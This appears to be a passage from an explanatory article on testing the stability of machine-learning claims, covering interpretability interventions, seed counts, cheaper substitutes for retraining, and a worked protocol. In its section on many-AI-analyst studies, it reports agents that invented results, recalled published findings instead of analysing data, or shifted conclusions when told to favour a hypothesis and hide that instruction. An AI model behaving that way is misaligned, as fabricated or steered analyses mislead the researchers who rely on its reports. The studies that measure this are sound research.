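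Predicting new cases is a stricter test if researchers commit to the prediction in advance, because they can't then choose the perturbations that favour their claim. But a correct prediction can still have the wrong explanation. The early-layer truth probes were nearly perfect on new affirmative statements but got negated ones backwards, probably because they had detected which words belong together.

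Claims about what a part of a network does also need causal intervention, in which researchers change the part and observe the effect. But Hu and colleagues explain that an intervention can show that a part matters without showing what it does. After researchers remove an attention head, later parts of the network may partly compensate, so the measured effect combines the loss of the head with the network's response to it. Hu and colleagues describe a similar problem in zebra finches. Briefly silencing one brain region disrupts their song immediately, but birds with permanent damage to that region recover.

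*Position* (2026) draws a related distinction between measuring what changed after an intervention and explaining why the change supports one particular mechanism. Its audit of 30 interpretability papers found that none had a section stating the assumptions needed for such an explanation.

The results of interventions can also be unstable. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) puts statistical guarantees on intervention scores and finds that the scores depend on how researchers choose the interventions. *FlyHack* (2026), which studied artificial networks wired like a fly's visual system, found that the size of an effect depended on the intervention, and that circuits differed between separately trained networks. It recommends that researchers state the model family, the intervention, the way of describing the circuit and the trained network for which a claim holds, which makes the claim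 narrower but much easier to defend.

A 2026 proposal combines all three kinds of evidence. Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, calls it Predict–Intervene–Validate:

- **Predict.** Researchers derive a prediction from the proposed mechanism, fix the standard for success, and only then generate the test data. They test the prediction on networks they haven't yet examined.
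- **Intervene.** They change the mechanism directly, with controls for other explanations, and check whether larger changes have larger effects.
- **Validate.** They test the claim under new conditions without adjusting any settings.

Bugaud tried this on a mechanism in small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time. The prediction had an AUROC of 0.97 on 300 new networks. Disrupting the mechanism broke the behaviour in all 393 cases, and the claim held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale. The most reassuring result is that 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses failed to meet the standards set in advance, since passing would mean little if nearly every hypothesis passed.

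Stability is part of two stages in this proposal rather than a separate stage. Testing on 300 new networks changes the training run, and validation changes the scale. The order makes sense because there is little point in checking how widely a mechanism holds before finding out whether it exists. The main limitation is that training 300 large language models to test one claim would be too expensive, although training 300 small recurrent networks is easy.

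The best order therefore depends on the claim. For a claim that a network can do something, one careful demonstration comes first. For a claim about a mechanism, intervention matters more than a stable description of the activations. A claim that recipe A makes better models than recipe B is general, so it has to hold when the seed, text and learning rate change. But the laboratory also wants to use the recipe for a model much larger than any it has tested. Its most informative experiment may be to predict A's lead at a larger size and then train both models at that size, because no number of small training runs can show that results from small models reliably predict results from large ones.

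## How can stability be tested when a large model is trained only once?

For most claims about large language models, the most informative perturbation would be to retrain the model with a new seed, new text or a different learning rate. Hardly anyone can afford the extra runs, which in PCS terms is a problem of computability. Most of the experiments in *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) used three seeds. In one configuration with 1.3 billion parameters, two runs converged and the run with seed 42 diverged. A team that had trained only with seed 42 would probably have concluded that the method fails at that size, while a team that had used only one of the other seeds would have seen no problem.

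Repeating a training run takes much less compute for a small model. By the approximation $C = 6ND$, training Chinchilla took about $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ operations. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes $1.2 \times 10^{20}$, so the same compute could train about 4,900 of them.

### How many runs are enough?

Suppose a share $p$ of training runs fail, independently of each other. The probability that $n$ runs all succeed, so that nobody notices the problem, is

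$$(1-p)^n$$

If one run in five fails, three runs all miss the failure with probability 0.51, ten with probability 0.11 and fourteen with probability 0.04. Rarer failures take many more runs to find:

| True failure rate | Chance that 3 runs miss it | Chance that 10 runs miss it | Chance that 14 runs miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 59 |
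| 10% | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 29 |
| 20% | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 14 |
| 40% | 0.22 | 0.01 | under 0.01 | 6 |

Estimating the failure rate takes more runs than seeing one failure. With one failure in three runs, as in the example with seed 42, the standard 95 percent confidence interval for the rate is 1 to 91 percent. If the true rate is 20 percent, estimating it with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points takes 64 runs.

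Averages of a continuous measure usually need fewer. If scores vary between runs with standard deviation $\sigma$, and researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ at the usual 5 percent significance level, each recipe needs about

$$n \approx 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

runs. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, the loss of a 300-million-parameter model had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both kinds of randomness changed. At that level of noise, detecting a difference of 0.01 takes about 11 runs per recipe, and a difference of 0.02 takes three. The formula assumes that researchers already know $\sigma$. If they have to estimate it from the same few runs, they need somewhat more.

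A less noisy metric can also reduce the number of runs needed. Heineman and colleagues replaced accuracy with the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. This raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems. The number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the square of this ratio, so the change would cut it about 34-fold if results vary across seeds as they do across the checkpoints used to measure noise. But this changes the stability target, since a model can give more probability to correct answers without solving more problems. A less noisy metric also doesn't help much if the runs fall into two clusters.

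### What the cheaper substitutes leave untested

Researchers who can't repeat a large run have several substitutes:

| Substitute | What it changes | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Many seeds at small scale | Starting weights and data order | Whether large models vary in the same way |
| Public collections of repeated runs | The same, with no new training | Other designs, texts and sizes |
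| Resetting part of a trained network | The reset layers and the training that follows | Differences in what the other layers had learned |
| Branching from a saved checkpoint | Training after that point | Differences that arise earlier |
| Several data experiments in one run | Small parts of the training text | The seed, and changes to the whole recipe |
| Comparing the last checkpoints of a run | The moment when training stops | Whether the whole run is an outlier |
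| Resampling the test questions | The test | All variation from training |
| Refitting data read off published charts | The analysis | Faults in the training, and runs missing from the chart |

Small models can overstate or understate the instability of large ones. In Fehlauer and colleagues' study, runs of the smallest model never became alike again late in training, so small models may exaggerate how much the predictions of large ones depend on the seed. But in Zhang and colleagues' experiments with noisy text, training diverged more often in larger models, so small models would have understated the risk.

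Public collections of repeated runs let researchers test stability without training models themselves, but few exist. PolyPythias has several seeds and several checkpoints, but stops at 410 million parameters. Heineman and colleagues released the 20 models with 1 billion parameters from their study of noise, along with test results for about 3,200 checkpoints. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, describe PolyPythias as the only public collection of its kind they know of, although Heineman and colleagues' release came before their paper. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, using eight seeds, and found large differences in accuracy on many benchmarks even when the data order was fixed. HellaSwag, the test of plausible continuations, was relatively stable, but Haupt and colleagues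 list it among the benchmarks with the most variable items. Both findings can be true if changes on individual questions mostly cancel in the average.

Partial resets and branching both save compute by sharing earlier training. Zhao and colleagues used partial resets to get 80 versions of Qwen2.5. To branch, researchers copy a partly trained network and continue training each copy differently. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found that extremely small changes early in training reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge, and that this effect shrinks rapidly as training continues. Copies that branch late will therefore tend to look more similar than networks trained separately from the start.

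The decline may not be smooth, however. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) made small changes of equal size to a small model's weights at different checkpoints and compared the next 200 steps of training with the unchanged run. The relative distance between the updates was 0.960 after a change at step 2,000 but 0.039 after one at step 4,000. Changing the data order affected held-out loss much more than these weight changes did. A branching experiment should therefore start from several checkpoints and also change the data order.

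In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments in a single training run. They retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens and altered 1.8 percent of the text. One experiment added test questions with their answers to measure how much this inflated the model's score. Including questions four times raised the score by about one percentage point, and including them 144 times raised it by 19. Five of the ten experiments repeated earlier studies, and all five reproduced the main findings.

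The experiments could have interfered with each other. Bordt and Pawelczyk checked for this by continuing training from a checkpoint with different experiments included, and found negligible interactions. Researchers could also repeat a small experiment within one run, for example by teaching the model several sets of invented facts, though all the repetitions would share a seed. They couldn't use this approach to compare recipes A and B, because a recipe changes nearly all the text.

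Substitutes that require no training cover even less, and none can replace another. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Heineman and colleagues found little noise from the choice of questions but a lot of variation between checkpoints, so a narrow error bar from resampling the questions would have been misleading. Refitting data from a chart can expose a faulty analysis, as it did for Chinchilla, but each point still comes from one training run.

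### Analysis by many AI agents

Perturbing the analysis takes much less compute than perturbing the training, but it takes people's time. In a many-analyst study, independent teams answer the same question using the same data, and the spread of their answers shows how much the result depends on the analyst. Researchers have begun to replace the teams with AI agents, which are language models that write and run code, read the output and write a report without human help.

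Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran agents based on four language models on three datasets: football referees' decisions, a trial of AI assistance for programmers, and American election surveys. Each agent had to estimate a quantity specified in advance, such as how much more often referees send off players with darker skin, but chose its own exclusions, control variables and statistical model. The researchers also varied the instructions, telling some agents that the hypothesis was probably false. In the most insistent version, they told agents to find the strongest possible support for the hypothesis and not to mention this instruction in the report.

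On the election data, estimates ranged from negative to positive, even among analyses that passed an audit. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most insistent instructions than under the sceptical ones, depending on the dataset. Telling the agent only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made a modest difference.

The auditor was also a language model, and it read the complete record of each session, including the code. It was needed because some agents in early tests had invented their results, and others had recalled the published football findings instead of analysing the data. Of 4,946 analyses, 3,303 (67 percent) passed. The auditor rejected 23 percent of analyses under neutral instructions and 57 percent under the most insistent ones. Excluding the rejected analyses narrowed the gap in conclusions but didn't close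 it. However, the auditor used the same language model as one of the four kinds of analyst, and it rejected that model's work least often. That model may have done better work, or the auditor may have missed mistakes it would have made itself.

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) first ran a pilot in which 150 agents tested six hypotheses about the trading of one investment fund. To test whether trading volume had grown, some agents measured volume in dollars and found a typical rise of 6.1 percent a year, while others counted shares and found a typical fall of 4.6 percent. This choice of measure explained 95 percent of the variation between agents.

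Gao and Xiao then tried to make the agents agree. Written reviews by other agents left the spread almost unchanged. Showing each agent the five top-rated reports reduced the spread sharply within some groups, but mainly through imitation. When measuring trading volume, 87 percent of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68 percent of those that had used shares switched to dollars. Agreement between agents that have seen each other's work is therefore poor evidence that a conclusion is stable.

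Their main method avoids this by dividing the work among agents. One agent lists the possible choices in a published study, and another rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid before anyone has seen an estimate. A third runs the selected combinations, and a fourth checks the code. For ten papers from management journals, the agents listed 1,857 options and rejected 281 as invalid. The code reviews found five errors serious enough to stop the process, including a faulty test that would have produced plausible numbers. The process cost between $28 and $96 per paper.

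Depending on the paper, the main published result kept its direction in 22 to 100 percent of the combinations, and was also statistically significant in 0 to 78 percent. These figures don't estimate how reliable the journal is, because Gao and Xiao chose some of the papers deliberately. A high share also doesn't prove a paper's conclusion. In one paper, 91 of 192 combinations supported the conclusion, but 90 of those also showed an "effect" before the supposed cause had occurred.

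Checking validity in advance prevents agents from rejecting options because of their results, but it doesn't make the ratings objective. When a second company's model repeated the whole process, it reached the same overall verdict on six papers and a different one on four. Three of the disagreements were about which significance test to use. In the fourth, the second model never proposed one of the control variables, and the share supporting the conclusion was 46 percent instead of 10 percent.

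### Do the agents choose as experts would?

They do so only partly. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents fitted a trend line, while 58 percent of the human teams in an earlier study with a similar design calculated relative changes. The wording of the instructions may have encouraged this.

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) ran two agents, Claude Code and Codex, 20 times each on a question that 73 human teams had already studied: whether immigration reduces support for social policy. The agents' estimates were mostly similar to the human teams'. None of the agents' statistical models matched a human one on all 174 recorded decisions, but this means little by itself because two human models typically differed a lot too. On a scale where 1 means identical choices, the median similarity was about 0.45 between human models, 0.45 between Codex and human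 models, and 0.38 between Claude Code and human models. Because the two agents were more similar to each other, at 0.55, adding a second agent broadens the range of choices less than adding a human team might.

Asking the agents to select results that favoured the hypothesis barely changed their estimates. But Claude Code went from calling the hypothesis supported in 10 percent of its reports to 90 percent, often because it had never stated what would count as support. Codex's conclusions changed much less. Researchers should therefore set the rule for reaching a conclusion themselves and apply it to the estimates, instead of relying on an agent's summary.

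Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, studied the same question and found that about 80 percent of the human analyses used methods that their agents also used. They propose an "m-value", the probability that a randomly chosen acceptable analysis gives a result at least as extreme as the reported one. Of the human analyses, 13.5 percent had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5 percent expected if people chose analyses the way the agents did. Miao and colleagues interpret this as a sign of selective reporting, but it could also mean that experts had good reasons for choices the agents rarely made.

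None of these studies concerns neural networks, but the method should work for them when the training runs are already finished. Agents could refit a scaling law to published losses, try different rules for excluding runs, or retrain a probe with other layers and labels. Researchers would have a better way to screen the results than in most social science, because they could require every fitted law to predict the loss of larger models that the agents hadn't seen. They would have to check that agents weren't just recalling the usual answer of 20 tokens per parameter, which an agent may already know. If the original runs used a badly chosen learning rate, it would affect every agent's analysis.

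### A protocol worked on one claim

In this invented example, a laboratory has trained one model at each of four sizes. On three-digit addition, the models with 250 and 500 million parameters get 1 and 2 percent of the sums right, and those with 1 and 2 billion get 71 and 83 percent. The laboratory wants to claim that this ability appears at 1 billion parameters.

The claim is about models of a certain size in general, so the stability target is the share of training runs that learn to add at each size, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. The laboratory counts a run as successful if the trained model gets at least half of 2,000 new sums exactly right. It also records the probability the model assigns to each correct answer, in case the jump comes from the all-or-nothing scoring.

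Next, it decides to set aside any run whose loss on held-out text is more than 0.1 above the median for its size, and to report the results with and without those runs. It doesn't screen runs by their arithmetic performance, because that would remove the failures it is trying to count.

The laboratory then chooses its perturbations, writes down the reason for each, and puts the cheapest first:

| Perturbation | Reason | Extra cost |
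|---|---|---|
| New sums, three wordings of the prompt, and a continuous score | Another team could have written a different test | Testing only |
| The last ten checkpoints | Training could have stopped slightly earlier | Testing only |
| 14 new runs at each of the two sizes, with new seeds and text samples, half at each of two common learning rates | Another team's run would probably have differed in all these ways | About $2.1 \times 10^{21}$ operations |
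| A different source of text or network design | The claim mentions neither | At least as much again |

This order lets the laboratory avoid training 28 more models if the jump disappears when the prompt changes. Those runs would take about as much compute as three runs of the 410-million-parameter Pythia, assuming 20 tokens per parameter. Changing the seed and the text together takes no more compute than changing one of them, but the laboratory then can't separate their effects.

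It also defines, before training, what would count as unstable. The claim passes if at least 12 of the 14 larger models succeed and at most 2 of the 14 smaller ones do. If the true success rate at 1 billion parameters is 95 percent, the chance that at least 12 of the 14 runs succeed is 97 percent. If the true rate is 60 percent, the chance is 4 percent.

Suppose the jump still appears with the new tests and checkpoints, and no run fails the screening. At 1 billion parameters, 9 of the 14 runs succeed, with scores between 66 and 84 percent, and the other five score below 5 percent. At 500 million, 3 of the 14 succeed. The claim fails in both respects. The laboratory should report the success rates as 64 percent (with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 87) and 21 percent (5 to 51), and show every score, because an average would hide the two clusters. Even the weaker claim that the larger models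 succeed more often is uncertain, because a standard exact test of the difference gives a p-value of 0.054.

If six of the nine successes at 1 billion parameters came from the lower learning rate, the laboratory might suspect that the ability depends on tuning, but it would need new runs to test that. The report should also state that the laboratory tried only one source of text, one network design and one length of training, so the success rates may not apply elsewhere.

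If the jump had occurred at 100 billion parameters, the laboratory could probably afford only the checks in the first two rows of the table. It could measure success rates in smaller models and extrapolate, but it would have only one run to check the prediction against. It could still claim that this particular network can add three-digit numbers, and that the result doesn't depend on the wording of the test or on using the last checkpoint.
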